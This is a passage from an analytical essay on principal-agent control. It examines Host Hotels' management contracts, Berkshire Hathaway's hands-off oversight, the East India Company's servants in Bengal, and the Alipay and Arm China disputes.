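In May 2004 the appeals court cut this to about $3.3 million, including $2 million in punitive damages. The court found no evidence of harm to support the largest item apart from punitive damages, $10.3 million for breaching Sheraton's duties as the owners' agent. The owners argued that a disloyal agent should give back some of its fees, which totaled $68.4 million over the life of the contract, but nobody had put that question to the jury. The court also rejected an antitrust claim that would have tripled part of the damages. In McKee's view, the owners' injury came from a broken contract and "the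 corruption of the principal-agent relationship", and suppliers who had refused to pay the surcharge were more direct victims of any harm to competition. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Refuses to Accommodate Hotel Owners' Commercial Bribery Claim* describes a similar claim by hotel owners against the manager Starwood, which another appeals court had rejected five days earlier.

Eleven years after the contract ended, the Sheraton Washington's owners won about 5% of what they had paid in fees. That might do little to deter a manager who thought only about money.

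An owner willing to pay damages can dismiss a manager faster. In *Woolley v. Embassy Suites* (1991), a California appeals court ruled that hotel owners could dismiss their manager before the contract ran out. The manager was the owners' agent, and a principal can withdraw an agent's authority even when doing so breaks a contract. The manager could sue for damages but could not get a court order to keep running the hotel. The damages might amount to years of lost fees, so an owner may still do better to keep a mediocre manager.

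### What keeps managers in line

Most managers probably behave better than you would expect from how their fees are calculated, partly because they have to compete for contracts. An owner can ask several chains for offers before signing, or hire an independent manager, who will usually accept a shorter contract that is easier to end. Independents run 11% of Host's rooms, and Host often pays Marriott or Hilton separately for the brand, typically 5% of room revenue. But once an owner has signed a thirty-year contract with a chain, competition does little to improve how that hotel is managed.

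Marriott has a lasting reason to protect its reputation with Host, which owns 48 hotels under Marriott's brands and may buy more. In 2023 Host and Hyatt began a programme to renovate six hotels, costing Host $550 million to $600 million. Hyatt agreed to let Host earn a higher return before paying any incentive fee, and guaranteed $40 million of profit to make up for the disruption. Marriott later made a similar deal for four hotels. An owner with a single hotel would probably struggle to get such terms.

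The owner can also sell. In early 2026 Host sold two Four Seasons resorts for $1.1 billion, having bought them for $925 million in 2021 and 2022, according to Hotel Investment Today's *Host boasts RevPAR gains optimistic 2026 guidance*. But selling a hotel often doesn't remove its manager. Most contracts with the big brands require the buyer to take over the contract and don't allow a sale to one of the manager's competitors. If a poor manager costs a hotel $1 million a year and has twenty years left on its contract, buyers who know this will offer less, so Host will still bear much of the loss. At some hotels Host has negotiated the right to sell without the manager, which can make the building worth more.

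### Two people per hotel

Owning hotels this way takes far more attention than owning shares through an index fund. If Host's 162 employees each work 250 days a year, they supply 40,500 working days for property valued at $10.6 billion in the company's accounts, or about 3,800 days per $1 billion. BlackRock's stewardship team had about four days for a $1 billion American stake. The comparison is rough, since Host's staff also buy hotels, plan renovations and keep the books. But each extra hotel comes with its own contract, budget and building to maintain, so Host couldn't grow to ten thousand hotels with the same staff.

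Even so, hiring managers has greatly raised Host's coordination limit. Wages and benefits at its hotels came to about $2 billion in 2025, and Host's 162 employees could not have directed a workforce of that size.

A manager can't easily take the building, because Host holds the title and American courts would enforce it. But the manager can keep, for decades, much of the control over how the hotel operates, including some of the residual control rights, which an owner would normally hold. For example, Host may need the manager's consent to hand a hotel's restaurants to an outside company.

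Host's 76 hotels are also less independent of each other than they look, because Marriott manages or franchises the ones that bring in about 64% of hotel revenue. Between 2014 and 2018, hackers had access to the guest database of Starwood, which Marriott bought during that time. If guests stopped trusting Marriott, Host would lose bookings at dozens of hotels at once, and its long contracts with Marriott would make it hard to change managers quickly.

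## Berkshire Hathaway: whole companies left to their managers

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate that Warren Buffett led from 1965 to the end of 2025, owns nearly all of its businesses outright. Unlike Host, which is not allowed to run its hotels and can't easily dismiss the companies that do, Berkshire could replace a chief executive or set a product's price whenever it wanted, but it almost never does such things.

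Berkshire Hathaway's *2025 Annual Report* counts 387,815 employees, of whom 28 work at headquarters in Omaha. The others work for a group of insurers and for 51 other businesses, including the railway BNSF, several electric utilities, the Pilot truck stops and See's Candies. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reported 288,000 employees and 24 people at headquarters.

The figure of 28 is a little misleading, because some of the subsidiaries are holding companies too and have some of the management layers that Berkshire avoids in Omaha. Marmon counts as one business but consists of more than 100, sorted into eleven groups, and the energy company has its own head office of 34 people.

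### Buying the manager with the company

In a 1986 letter to shareholders, which The Investments Blog (2011) reprints, Buffett wrote that he and his partner Charlie Munger had only two jobs, which were to attract and keep good managers and to decide where to invest the money. The first job had not been very hard, since the managers usually came with the companies. Berkshire looks for a business whose managers have run it well for years and want to carry on, even if the sale makes them rich. It promises to leave them alone and hardly ever sells what it buys.

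That promise also saves Berkshire some of the work of finding companies to buy, because owners who care what happens to their company approach Berkshire themselves. In 2025 the chief executive of Bell Laboratories, a family-owned maker of rodent poison, wrote to Buffett to suggest that Berkshire buy the company, and Berkshire did.

Once Berkshire owns a company, the company's spare cash goes to headquarters. BNSF generated $8.1 billion from its operations in 2025 and paid $4.4 billion of it to Berkshire. The insurers paid $29 billion, close to the most that regulators allowed without special approval. This gives Berkshire a form of control that takes very little attention, because managers have no large cash reserves to spend on needless expansion and have to ask before doing anything very expensive.

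Buffett's letters of the 1980s and 1990s describe simple rules for managers' pay. A manager's bonus depends on the results of the business they run, not on Berkshire's share price. Where a business needs a lot of capital, Berkshire charges the manager for using more of it and gives credit for returning some. Suppose a manager who gets 10% of profit wants $10 million for a plant that will earn 8% a year. Without a charge, the plant would add $80,000 to the bonus. With a charge of 15%, the plant counts as a loss of $700,000 and takes $70,000 off the bonus, so the manager drops the idea without headquarters having to review it. The hotel managers' fees, which are based on revenue, are not adjusted for capital in this way.

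Headquarters sets no budgets or targets. *Here's the one-page memo Warren Buffett sent to his managers* (Coacci, 2025) reproduces a 2014 memo in which Buffett told the managers to clear only three things with him: acquisitions, unusually large capital spending, and changes to staff retirement benefits. A generous pension promise can cost billions long after the manager who made it has left.

### What stays in Omaha

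Berkshire's headquarters leaves prices, products, hiring, suppliers and almost every other day-to-day decision to the managers of its subsidiaries, but it has to keep a few decisions for itself. It compares investments across subsidiaries, because the head of BNSF has no way of knowing whether a spare billion would earn more in the electricity grid. It also decides whether to fire a subsidiary's chief executive, since chief executives can't make that decision about themselves. And because some risks in one subsidiary, such as a badly priced insurance contract or a scandal, could hurt all the others, Berkshire's chief executive also serves as its chief risk officer.

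Berkshire's method raises the coordination limit a long way but doesn't remove it, because these decisions still multiply as Berkshire grows. If chief executives last ten years on average, Berkshire has to choose about five a year for its 51 businesses. With 5,000 businesses, it would have to choose 500 a year, or two every working day, which is too many to choose carefully.

Berkshire chooses its managers carefully instead of supervising them, so its approach depends on choosing well. Suppose a bad manager costs the owner 20 a year, and close supervision would prevent the whole loss but cost 3 a year per company. If one manager in ten is bad, leaving them all alone costs an average of 2 a year per company, which is cheaper than supervision. If one in five is bad, it costs 4, and the owner should supervise. An owner who chooses well can avoid the yearly cost of supervision, and one that could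 copy a trusted manager might hardly have to choose at all.

Berkshire chooses its first manager at each company on decades of evidence, but choosing the second is harder. Buffett asked every manager for a private letter naming the person who should take over if the manager became incapacitated overnight. The managers know their deputies far better than Buffett does, but relying on them means that Berkshire trusts someone it chose for running a business, such as a furniture shop, to judge who should run it next.

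Larcker and Tayan (2015) surveyed the chief executives of Berkshire's subsidiaries for *Trust and Consequences*. All who answered said that the businesses shared a culture and that it would outlast Buffett (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). That is mildly reassuring, but the survey covered only executives whom Berkshire had picked and who had stayed.

### The question Buffett didn't ask

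David Sokol ran Berkshire's energy business and then its private-jet company, NetJets, and many people expected him to succeed Buffett. In late 2010 Citigroup bankers suggested to him that Berkshire might buy the chemicals company Lubrizol. On December 17 they told him that Lubrizol's chief executive would tell the company's board about Berkshire's interest. In early January Sokol bought about $10 million of Lubrizol shares and then recommended the company to Buffett. In March 2011 Berkshire agreed to buy Lubrizol for about $9 billion, which left Sokol with a paper profit of around $3 million.

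Sokol had mentioned only in passing that he owned the shares. Buffett learned of Citigroup's role after the announcement, when a banker there called to congratulate him. Sokol resigned within weeks. In his first statement, Buffett praised Sokol's work and said there would be no further comment. Fortune (2011) contrasted this with his old promise to be ruthless with anyone who damaged a firm's reputation. A month later, the board's audit committee found that Sokol had broken company policy and given "misleadingly incomplete disclosures", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkshire Hathaway says former exec misled Warren Buffett* (2011).

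Sokol's lawyer replied in a statement, reprinted by The Aleph Blog, that Sokol had been studying Lubrizol since the summer, that his employment contract allowed such investments, and that Buffett had heard about the shares twice before talking to Lubrizol. The SEC looked into the trades and brought no case.

The money was trivial for Berkshire. But lack of time, the usual excuse for light supervision, doesn't apply here. Sokol was one of the managers Buffett knew best, and was helping with acquisitions, one of the few jobs Berkshire handles centrally. Buffett admitted at that year's shareholder meeting that he should have asked when Sokol had bought the shares. The question would have taken five seconds, but Buffett didn't ask it because he trusted Sokol.

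### Pilot and the price of the last fifth

The trouble at Pilot, the largest truck-stop chain in North America, came from a contract. Berkshire bought Pilot from the Haslam family in three steps. *Berkshire buys Haslam family's remaining 20% Pilot stake* gives the stakes and prices for the first two, and Wachtell Lipton's *Pilot Corporation in the $2.6 billion sale of its remaining interest* gives the price of the last.

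| Date | Stake bought | Price | Implied value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.6% | $2.76 billion | $7.2 billion |
| January 2023 | 41.4% | $8.2 billion | $19.8 billion |
| January 2024 | 20% | $2.6 billion | $13.0 billion |

For 60 days each year, the Haslams could make Berkshire buy their last 20% of Pilot at a price based on its profit before interest and tax. After taking control in 2023, Berkshire adopted "pushdown" accounting, in which a subsidiary's own books show its assets at the price the buyer paid for them. Higher asset values mean more depreciation each year, which lowers profit. If the price were ten times profit, an extra $100 million of depreciation would cut the value of the company by $1 billion and the Haslams' share by $200 million, even though the truck stops' sales had not changed.

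The family sued, and Berkshire countersued, accusing Jimmy Haslam of trying to bribe Pilot executives with payments worth several times their annual pay (Fortune, 2023). Berkshire argued that the executives would push up that year's profit in return, and the family denied it. On the same assumption, each extra $1 million of profit would have brought the Haslams $2 million. They settled with Berkshire just before the trial, so no court decided who was right.

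Because a formula replaced negotiation, the two sides didn't have to agree on what Pilot was worth, but both had a motive to influence the number that went into the formula. Although Berkshire prefers not to interfere with its managers, it still wants to be able to. It put money into Pilot in 2017 but had no right to manage it until 2023, and Greg Abel, who succeeded Buffett as chief executive in January 2026, writes in the annual report: "That mistake will not happen again."

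### Visible and invisible costs

In his 2014 memo, Buffett told managers that somebody at Berkshire was doing something wrong that day, because 330,000 people can't all get through a day without bad behaviour. Even if each had only a one in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong on a given day, Berkshire would average more than three incidents daily and have a day without any about once a month. Buffett never claimed that light supervision would catch everything, and he asked managers to report bad news quickly and to act at the first sign of impropriety.

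Buffett explained why he did not supervise more in an earlier letter, which The Race to the Bottom's *Berkshire Beyond Buffett* quotes. Berkshire would "rather suffer the visible costs of a few bad decisions" than the invisible costs of decisions that a bureaucracy makes slowly or never. Buffett once intervened at the car insurer GEICO, persuading it, against its managers' advice, to offer a credit card, and the venture lost about $50 million.

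It's a good argument but hard to test, because nobody can add up the decisions that a bureaucracy would have delayed. Some of the harm from light supervision is hidden too, since a fraud may never be discovered. The Sokol affair came to light through a banker's phone call and the Pilot dispute through a lawsuit, both from outsiders with no supervisory role.

### A layer by another name

Abel had overseen the businesses outside insurance since 2018. In his first letter to shareholders, he promised that they would keep their autonomy and said that there are no layers of management. Yet Adam Johnson, the head of NetJets, is now also president of a group of 32 consumer, service and retail companies. His role is a layer of management, though a sensible response to a coordination limit. If Abel spent 250 working days a year on nothing but the 51 businesses, each would get about five days. With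 Johnson looking after 32 of them, Abel has 20 people to deal with and more than twelve days for each.

Berkshire has also hired its first general counsel. Johnson and the head of BNSF joined Abel on stage at the annual meeting in May. In September 2026, Buffett stepped down as chairman and his son Howard took over, according to KSL's *Factbox-Key executives running Berkshire Hathaway's $1 trillion empire*.

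Abel seems readier than Buffett to criticise a subsidiary in public. BNSF kept 34.5% of its revenue as operating profit in 2025, and in the letter Abel calls the gap to the best railways "too wide". Each percentage point is worth about $230 million a year. Union Pacific, its main rival, keeps roughly 40%, so matching it would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, or 16% of the cash BNSF's operations generate. Some of the gap may reflect the freight BNSF carries. Still, it is the nearest thing Berkshire has to a measured loss from leaving managers alone, and it is far larger than what Sokol made.

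### One conglomerate out of how many?

People study Berkshire because it did well. Suppose 1,000 conglomerates had adopted its method in 1965, and bad luck had eliminated half of the survivors every ten years. About 16 would be left today, all with admirers who credited the method. There is also no group of similar companies to compare Berkshire with. Munger wrote that he knew of no other large corporation with even half the elements of Berkshire's system (Fortune, 2015).

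Studies of conglomerates in general disagree about whether diversification lowers a company's value. In *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995), Philip Berger and Eli Ofek valued each division of a diversified company as if it were a typical independent firm in the same industry. The actual companies were worth 13% to 15% less than the sum of these values. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf found in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (2002) that the businesses conglomerates bought were already selling at a discount, which explained much of the gap. In *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (2004), Belén Villalonga used more detailed data on what companies do and found that the diversified ones were worth more.

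So owning unrelated businesses probably does less damage than the early figures suggested, though it isn't a reliable way to get rich either. These studies are also weak evidence about leaving managers alone, because most conglomerates have a head office that sets budgets and targets.

Berkshire's shares gained 19.7% a year from 1965 to 2025, against 10.5% for the S&P 500 with dividends, but nearly all of that lead dates from before 2005. Compounding the yearly figures in the annual report shows that Berkshire's shares grew 8.6-fold from 2005 to 2025 and the index grew 8.5-fold. Neither period shows how much delegation contributed, because the results also depend on Buffett's choice of shares, on investing the insurers' money and, lately, on holding more than $370 billion in cash and government debt.

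Berkshire is only one case, but it shows that an owner with a couple of dozen staff can hold companies with hundreds of thousands of workers for decades, keep control of them and roughly match the market. How often other owners would succeed at this is unknown.

### Six or seven days per billion

If all 28 people at headquarters work 250 days a year, they supply 7,000 working days a year to a company that Fortune valued at $1.07 trillion in July 2026. That is six or seven days per $1 billion, compared with about four for BlackRock's stewardship team and 3,800 for Host. Berkshire gives its holdings about as little attention as an index fund manager does, though it could make a subsidiary do almost anything legal. Because it leaves those powers unused, it finds out late about problems such as a weak railway or a dishonest colleague.

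A subsidiary's manager can waste money but can't easily take the company from Berkshire. Delegates sometimes grow stronger than their owner, as the English East India Company's did, but Berkshire's managers have no votes or cash pile, and their boss can dismiss them. Courts and regulators can take more from Berkshire than a manager can. PacifiCorp, one of its utilities, has paid large settlements over wildfires in 2020.

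The other possible takers are Berkshire's own shareholders. Buffett holds roughly 30% of the votes, enough to discourage anyone who wants to break up the company. After he dies, all his shares will go to philanthropy over about ten years. Whoever controls Berkshire after that could start managing the subsidiaries closely, or sell them, and the families who sold to Buffett because he promised to do neither would have no say.

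## The English East India Company: agents six months away

The English East India Company's employees in Asia at first had no more power over their owner than Berkshire's managers have over theirs. By 1765 they commanded an army and controlled the taxes of Bengal, which had far more people than Britain.

The Company received its royal charter on 31 December 1600, which gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, describes how its owners governed it. Anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much more they held. Each year the voters elected 24 directors from those holding at least £2,000 of stock. The directors met every Wednesday in London. Until 1784 the shareholders could overrule the directors, which few shareholders can do today.

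In Asia, salaried employees called servants bought pepper, cotton, silk and tea for the directors to auction in London. A new servant spent five years as a "writer" (clerk) and three as a "factor" (trading agent) before becoming a merchant. A merchant might then join the council that ran Bombay, Madras or Calcutta.

### Orders that came too late

The directors' orders for cloth could specify the thread, the weave and even the stiffness. But *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) reports that London was six to eight months away by sea. A servant who wrote home with a question waited more than a year for an answer, and by then the price had moved or the local ruler had changed his mind.

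The directors knew that events could make their orders impracticable. In a 1732 letter quoted in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004), they told the council in Bengal that if some accident did so, they would "never be displeased" with sensible measures to limit the damage. In effect, they handed over many of their residual control rights because they couldn't use them in time. The problem was how much could happen between one instruction and the next, so an owner who can send messages instantly could still face it if its delegates work very fast.

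Promises of future reward were weak too. Of the servants who joined in Bengal between 1700 and 1724, 31% were dead within five years.

### Paying people by letting them trade

The Company first relied on oaths and on bonds, under which an employee promised to forfeit a large sum if he broke the rules. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, complained of having to give both, and left it to his colleagues' consciences to judge how well they had kept their word. Barlow later became a private trader himself.

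Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that bonds and salaries did little to make the Company's contracts with its employees work. It took an employee eleven years to reach a salary of £40 a year, about the least that a middle-class family in England could live on. Hejeebu argues that the contracts worked because the Company let employees trade within Asia for themselves and dismissed those who served it badly.

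Casas-Arce and Hejeebu report what servants in Bengal sent home between 1747 and 1756:

| Years of service | Average sent home per servant per year |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | £139 |
| 6–10 | £406 |
| 11–15 | £1,416 |
| 16–20 | £2,297 |

The later averages leave out everyone who had died or gone home, so a new recruit could not count on reaching them. But those who did reach them had a great deal to lose, because their own business depended on their job. In 1717 the Mughal emperor had exempted the Company from customs and inland taxes in Bengal for a small yearly payment, and the servants claimed the exemption for their own goods. They also used the Company's fortified warehouses, and often its ships and armed escorts. A dismissed servant typically had a year to settle his accounts before sailing home.

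Suppose a senior servant with five years left earns a salary of £60 a year and another £2,300 a year from private trade, and is considering a fraud that carries a one in four chance of dismissal. If dismissal would cost him only his salary, the expected cost of the fraud is £75. If he would lose his private trade too, it is £2,950, so he will avoid most small frauds. The Company gets this protection without paying higher wages.

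This goes against a well-known 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that an employer should allow outside business only when employees bear more of the financial consequences of their main job, because otherwise their attention will drift to their own affairs. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu reply that outside business can itself motivate employees to do their main job well, if they lose that business when they do the job badly.

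The threat of dismissal was real. Of 303 servants who went to Bengal between 1700 and 1756, the Company dismissed, suspended or transferred 40, and senior servants had a 23% chance of dismissal. That figure also suggests that the threat often failed to deter them. The directors judged servants mainly by whether the goods on the yearly order list arrived in the right quantity and quality, which gave servants a reason to send good cloth but not to keep the peace with their neighbours.

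### Captains who missed the season

Ships' captains could carry some goods of their own between Asian ports, but the Company wanted them to load and come straight home. Many stayed on to trade, using ships the Company was paying to hire. In some seasons the charges for late return may have reached 36% of profits.

Captains did not record private trade in the Company's books, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the routes. For 1680 to 1764, they flagged a voyage as private trade if it stayed in Asia longer than that season's average and returned to a port it had already visited, ignoring simple trips between two ports. Of 1,070 voyages, 288 met both criteria. As a check, they counted how many of the regions on each route the captain already knew, since a private trader would need local knowledge. They had flagged 66% of voyages where the captain knew at least four regions, compared with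 18% where the captain knew only one.

Erikson and Bearman then mapped the Company's network of ports and removed the flagged voyages. The network split in two in the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728. Removing an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage, as did removing voyages at random. Private traders were also twice as likely to find new ports. Erikson and Bearman conclude that disobedient captains connected Asia's separate markets, giving the Company better price information and more than one source of supply.

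Part of this result is built into the method, though. A voyage that loops around several ports adds more links than one that goes out and back, whatever the captain's motive, so removing the loops was bound to hurt the network most. The study also doesn't measure whether a well-connected network made a profit for shareholders.

The directors didn't plan any of it. They kept demanding a "speedy passage" and offered bonuses to punctual captains. But until the 1780s the owners of the hired ships could sell the post of captain, so the Company had little control over who got it.

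The two readings mostly concern different people. The servants Hejeebu describes traded with permission and lost their business if the Company dismissed them, while the captains went beyond what they were allowed and were harder to remove. Both readings make private trade look less like theft than the directors' complaints suggest, but Hejeebu offers better evidence that the owners gained from it.

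Keeping the trade for the owner didn't solve the problem either. The rival Dutch company refused to share trade within Asia and ran everything through Batavia, now Jakarta, where its officials siphoned off profits and failed to open direct trade with China. The company later loosened its rules. Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, used records of more than half a million Dutch seafarers and found that monitoring reduced desertion as long as private trade remained subordinate to the company's hierarchy. Once the company put private trade first, social ties between the men reduced desertion more than monitoring did.

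### The army in Bengal

The English Company had kept soldiers to guard its warehouses, and the directors worried about the expense. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, a former Company clerk turned soldier, recaptured it. In June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey, after secretly agreeing to put one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, on the throne. The directors could not have heard of the plan until long after the battle.

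Mir Jafar gave Clive £234,000. At the rate in the table, a servant with sixteen to twenty years' service would have needed about a century to send that much home. Mir Jafar later granted Clive the rent that the Company owed for land around Calcutta, about £27,000 a year, so the Company had to pay rent to its own employee.

Other servants used their new power to push into Bengal's inland trade, still paying no tax, and sold their tax passes to Indian merchants. The next nawab, Mir Qasim, responded in 1763 by abolishing the taxes for everyone, which wiped out the servants' advantage. The quarrel led to a war, which the Company's army won in 1764. A year later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue. Private trade had helped keep servants loyal, but it had also helped start a war that their employers in London hadn't chosen.

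The directors' order forbidding large presents reached Calcutta in January 1765. Mir Jafar died within weeks, and nine of the Company's servants shared about £140,000 from his successor. That was around £15,500 each, or nearly seven years of a senior servant's remittances. In the earlier example, a servant facing certain dismissal with five years left would lose £11,800. The threat of dismissal was no smaller than in the 1740s, but the gifts had grown larger than the income a servant risked losing.

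Dismissing people also became harder. When Clive returned as governor and cut army officers' extra pay in 1766, many resigned together. Clive broke the protest, but the British Library's index to the Company's records lists officers being restored as well as dismissed. William Bolts, a Company servant who made £90,000 in six years, defied the authorities in Bengal for two years before they deported him. He then ruined a former governor through the courts and set up rival trading posts under Austrian protection.

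Rich servants could also influence their employer from London. In 1763 Clive reportedly spent £100,000 on Company stock and divided it among people who would vote as he wished, which got around the rule of one vote per shareholder.

### Parliament steps in

Clive predicted that Bengal's revenue would bring in a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. Robins reports that the Company's share price more than doubled between 1757 and 1769, to £276. But the army was expensive, the government in London demanded part of the money, and shareholders insisted on high dividends. The Company's servants in Bengal also accepted cash from people who wanted to send money home, and gave them bills that the Company had to pay in London. They issued more of these bills than the directors wanted. Then, in 1770, famine killed between one and ten million people in Bengal.

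In 1772 the Company ran short of money and asked the government for help. It got a loan of £1.4 million, which came with a new law, the Regulating Act of 1773. Macmillan's *From the British East India Company to the British Empire in India* explains that Parliament thought the Company corrupt, so the Act created a governor-general to exercise political authority over the Company's territory.

In 1782 the House of Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general. The company's directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them. Some shareholders owed their fortunes or their relatives' jobs to the way India was run, so the shareholders no longer all wanted the same thing. The India Act of 1784 put the directors under a government board and ended the shareholders' power to overrule decisions the board had approved.

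### Money and direction

Long-term shareholders did surprisingly well financially. The share price halved in the fifteen years after 1769, which hurt anyone who had bought at the peak. But the fall only returned the price to about its level before Plassey, and shareholders had collected dividends throughout. After 1784 the government increasingly guaranteed those dividends, and the share price reached £298 in 1824.

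Shareholders lost the power to direct the Company far more completely, first to its employees, who made war and peace without them, and then to Parliament. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, its remaining commercial business in 1833 and the government of India in 1858. By the end, shareholders had cash-flow rights and almost nothing else, much like savers in an index fund.

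The Company's history in Bengal shows two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is a loss the owner can estimate. Before 1757 the directors knew roughly what private trade cost them, paid lower salaries because of it, and could decide whether the business was still worth having. The second is an agent the owner can no longer dismiss, or who is no longer hurt by dismissal. Past losses are then a poor guide to future ones, because the threat of dismissal no longer limits them. A modern manager can reach that position by refusing to leave, as one at Arm China did. Clive did not need to refuse, because he could go home rich.

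Host's hotel managers are also hard to dismiss, but a contract fixes their fees and a court will enforce it. In Bengal, before Parliament intervened, the Company servants who broke the rules largely controlled their enforcement.

For most of the Company's life, its shareholders gave it very little attention, perhaps a few meetings a year, and its 24 directors gave it not much more than their Wednesdays and committee work. Governing a country required far more attention. In 1773 a parliamentary Select Committee investigating the Company reported that its members could not get through the "multiplicity of matter" even with "their utmost diligence".

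The owners always had narrow control over their servants. They could get particular goods delivered to London, which was most of what they wanted for a century and a half, but they could not stop a war that had begun six months earlier.

The Company's servants took much of the return throughout, but this became dangerous when the servants no longer depended on the Company's goodwill to do it. The British state took control of the Company. The people of Bengal suffered most, and they had no vote in the Company or in Parliament. The government had agreed to pay £200 for every £100 of the Company's stock, which was liquidated in 1874.

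## Alipay, Arm China and Nexperia: owners who lost control of businesses they owned

The East India Company's directors lost control of Bengal partly because a letter took half a year to arrive. Yahoo, Arm and Wingtech had telephones, lawyers and board seats, but they still lost control of businesses they owned in whole or in part. In each dispute, someone else held something the business couldn't operate without, such as a licence, a company stamp or a factory.

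Under accounting rules, a parent company adds a subsidiary's sales and profits to its own only while it controls the subsidiary, and owning shares doesn't prove control. When the parent loses control, it must deconsolidate the subsidiary, or take it out of its accounts. This happened with Alipay, Arm China and Nexperia's Chinese factories.

### Alipay and the payment licence

Jack Ma founded Alibaba, an internet company that ran Taobao, China's largest online retail site, and Alipay, the payment service that Taobao's customers used. The American company Yahoo owned 43% of Alibaba according to Saba's *Alibaba says Yahoo was told of Alipay deal in 2009*, or 40% by other counts. The Japanese company SoftBank owned about 31%. Together they owned more than two-thirds of the shares but held only two of the four board seats. Ma and his colleague Joseph Tsai held the other two.

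In June 2009 Alibaba's managers began moving Alipay to a Chinese company whose majority owner was Ma. They completed the transfer in August 2010 for a total price of about 330 million yuan ($50 million). Alibaba still controlled Alipay through contracts until early 2011, when those contracts ended and Alibaba removed Alipay from its consolidated accounts.

Yahoo said that it and SoftBank heard about this only on 31 March 2011. In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Yahoo left in dark in Alibaba's latest move*, Yahoo objected to the August 2010 transfer and the deconsolidation, and said that neither the board nor the shareholders had approved them. Alibaba replied that it had told the directors in July 2009 that a majority of Alipay's shares had been transferred. Ma called the process "100 percent legal and 100 percent transparent", according to *Jack Ma*, an article on Alibaba's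 own news site, Alizila. Both accounts could be partly true, because the board could have heard about the first transfer in 2009 but not about the later steps.

Ma's reason was that Alipay needed a licence, which China's central bank began to require of payment companies in 2010. The rules left the treatment of foreign investors to future regulations, according to Alibaba's prospectus, as reported by Daily Sabah (2014). The central bank had not written those regulations when it issued the first licences, according to NDTV. So a company with foreign owners couldn't know whether or when it would get a licence. Ma argued that without one Alipay would have to close, and that Taobao might have to close too.

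That is a decent argument for moving Alipay to a Chinese owner, but it doesn't explain why the owner had to be Ma or why the price was so low. Ma was on both sides of the sale, as Alibaba's chief executive and as the main buyer.

### What Yahoo and SoftBank got back

Yahoo told its shareholders about the transfer of Alipay in May 2011. By late July its shares had lost a quarter of their value, as the Associated Press (2011) reported, and the hedge fund manager David Einhorn had sold all of his.

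Yahoo could have sued to win Alipay back for Alibaba, but winning might have been worse than losing, because a foreign-owned Alipay could have lost its licence. Suppose Alipay was worth $5 billion with a licence and nothing without one. If Yahoo had a 40% chance of winning, and Alipay then had a 50% chance of keeping its licence, a lawsuit would have been worth 0.4 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $1 billion, before subtracting the damage to Taobao if its customers couldn't pay. Five days after the disclosure, Yahoo and Alibaba announced that they were negotiating.

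They reached a settlement on 29 July 2011. Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2011), a filing with the SEC, sets out the terms:

- Each year, Alipay would pay Alibaba 49.9% of its pre-tax profit, in return for technology and software services.
- If Alipay listed on a stock market or someone bought it, Alibaba would receive 37.5% of its value, but no less than $2 billion and no more than $6 billion. This included a $500 million note that Ma and Tsai's company issued to Alibaba.
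- Taobao would keep using Alipay on preferential terms, and the directors whom Yahoo and SoftBank had chosen would approve the fees each year.
- Ma and Tsai would pledge 50 million of their Alibaba shares as security.
- Yahoo and SoftBank would give up their legal claims, and Alibaba's board would approve the transfer after the fact.

Because of the cap, all growth in Alipay's value above $16 billion went to its new owners, so if Alipay came to be worth $100 billion, Alibaba would get only 6% of it. The pledged shares were also weak security. At $13.54 each, the price at which Yahoo sold about half of its Alibaba shares back to Alibaba in 2012, they were worth $677 million, which would cover the note but only a third of the $2 billion minimum.

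Still, $2 billion is forty times what Ma's company had paid. And the terms later improved. In 2014, when Alibaba was preparing to list in New York, it renegotiated with Alipay's parent, by then called Ant. The new deal gave Alibaba 37.5% of Ant's pre-tax profit, which covered other financial businesses besides Alipay. In September 2019 Alibaba swapped this for a 33% stake in Ant, as Zhang (2019), in *Alibaba Buys Third of Ant Financial, Ending Profit Share Deal*, reported. Investors had valued Ant at about $150 billion the year before, so a third of it was worth $50 billion on paper, more than eight times the old cap. (Chinese regulators stopped Ant's own listing in 2020, and its value has fallen since.)

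An investor who held 43% of Alibaba throughout would have had a claim on $43 of every $100 that Alipay earned before the transfer, about $21 after the 2011 settlement, and about $14 after the swap for Ant shares. So the owners got back a good part of the money, but never the right to decide what Alipay does. Alibaba still owned a third of Ant in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant's Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026). In its annual report for that year, Alibaba still lists its reliance on Alipay and possible conflicts of interest with Ant among its business risks.

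### Arm China and the company seal

Arm, a British company that SoftBank owned, designs chips and licenses the designs to manufacturers. In 2018 SoftBank sold 51% of Arm's Chinese subsidiary, Arm China, to a group of Chinese investors led by the private equity firm Hopu. Arm then licensed its designs to Chinese customers only through Arm China. The Wire China later reported that Arm held 48% of the company, Hopu a little over 35% and other Chinese investors about 17%.

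Allen Wu, a long-time Arm executive, ran Arm China. In June 2020 its board voted 7 to 1 to remove him. According to SemiAnalysis' *The semiconductor heist of the century*, Wu had offered customers discounts if they invested in his own firm, Alphatecture. Wu denied any conflict of interest and refused to leave.

Wu could stay because of two features of Chinese company law. Every company registers one person with the government as its legal representative. What that person signs in the company's name binds the company, even if its internal rules forbade it, unless the other side knew or should have known about those rules. A company also has an official seal, or chop, a stamp that serves as its signature and that banks, tax offices and courts expect to see on documents. Wu was the legal representative and held both the seal and the business licence.

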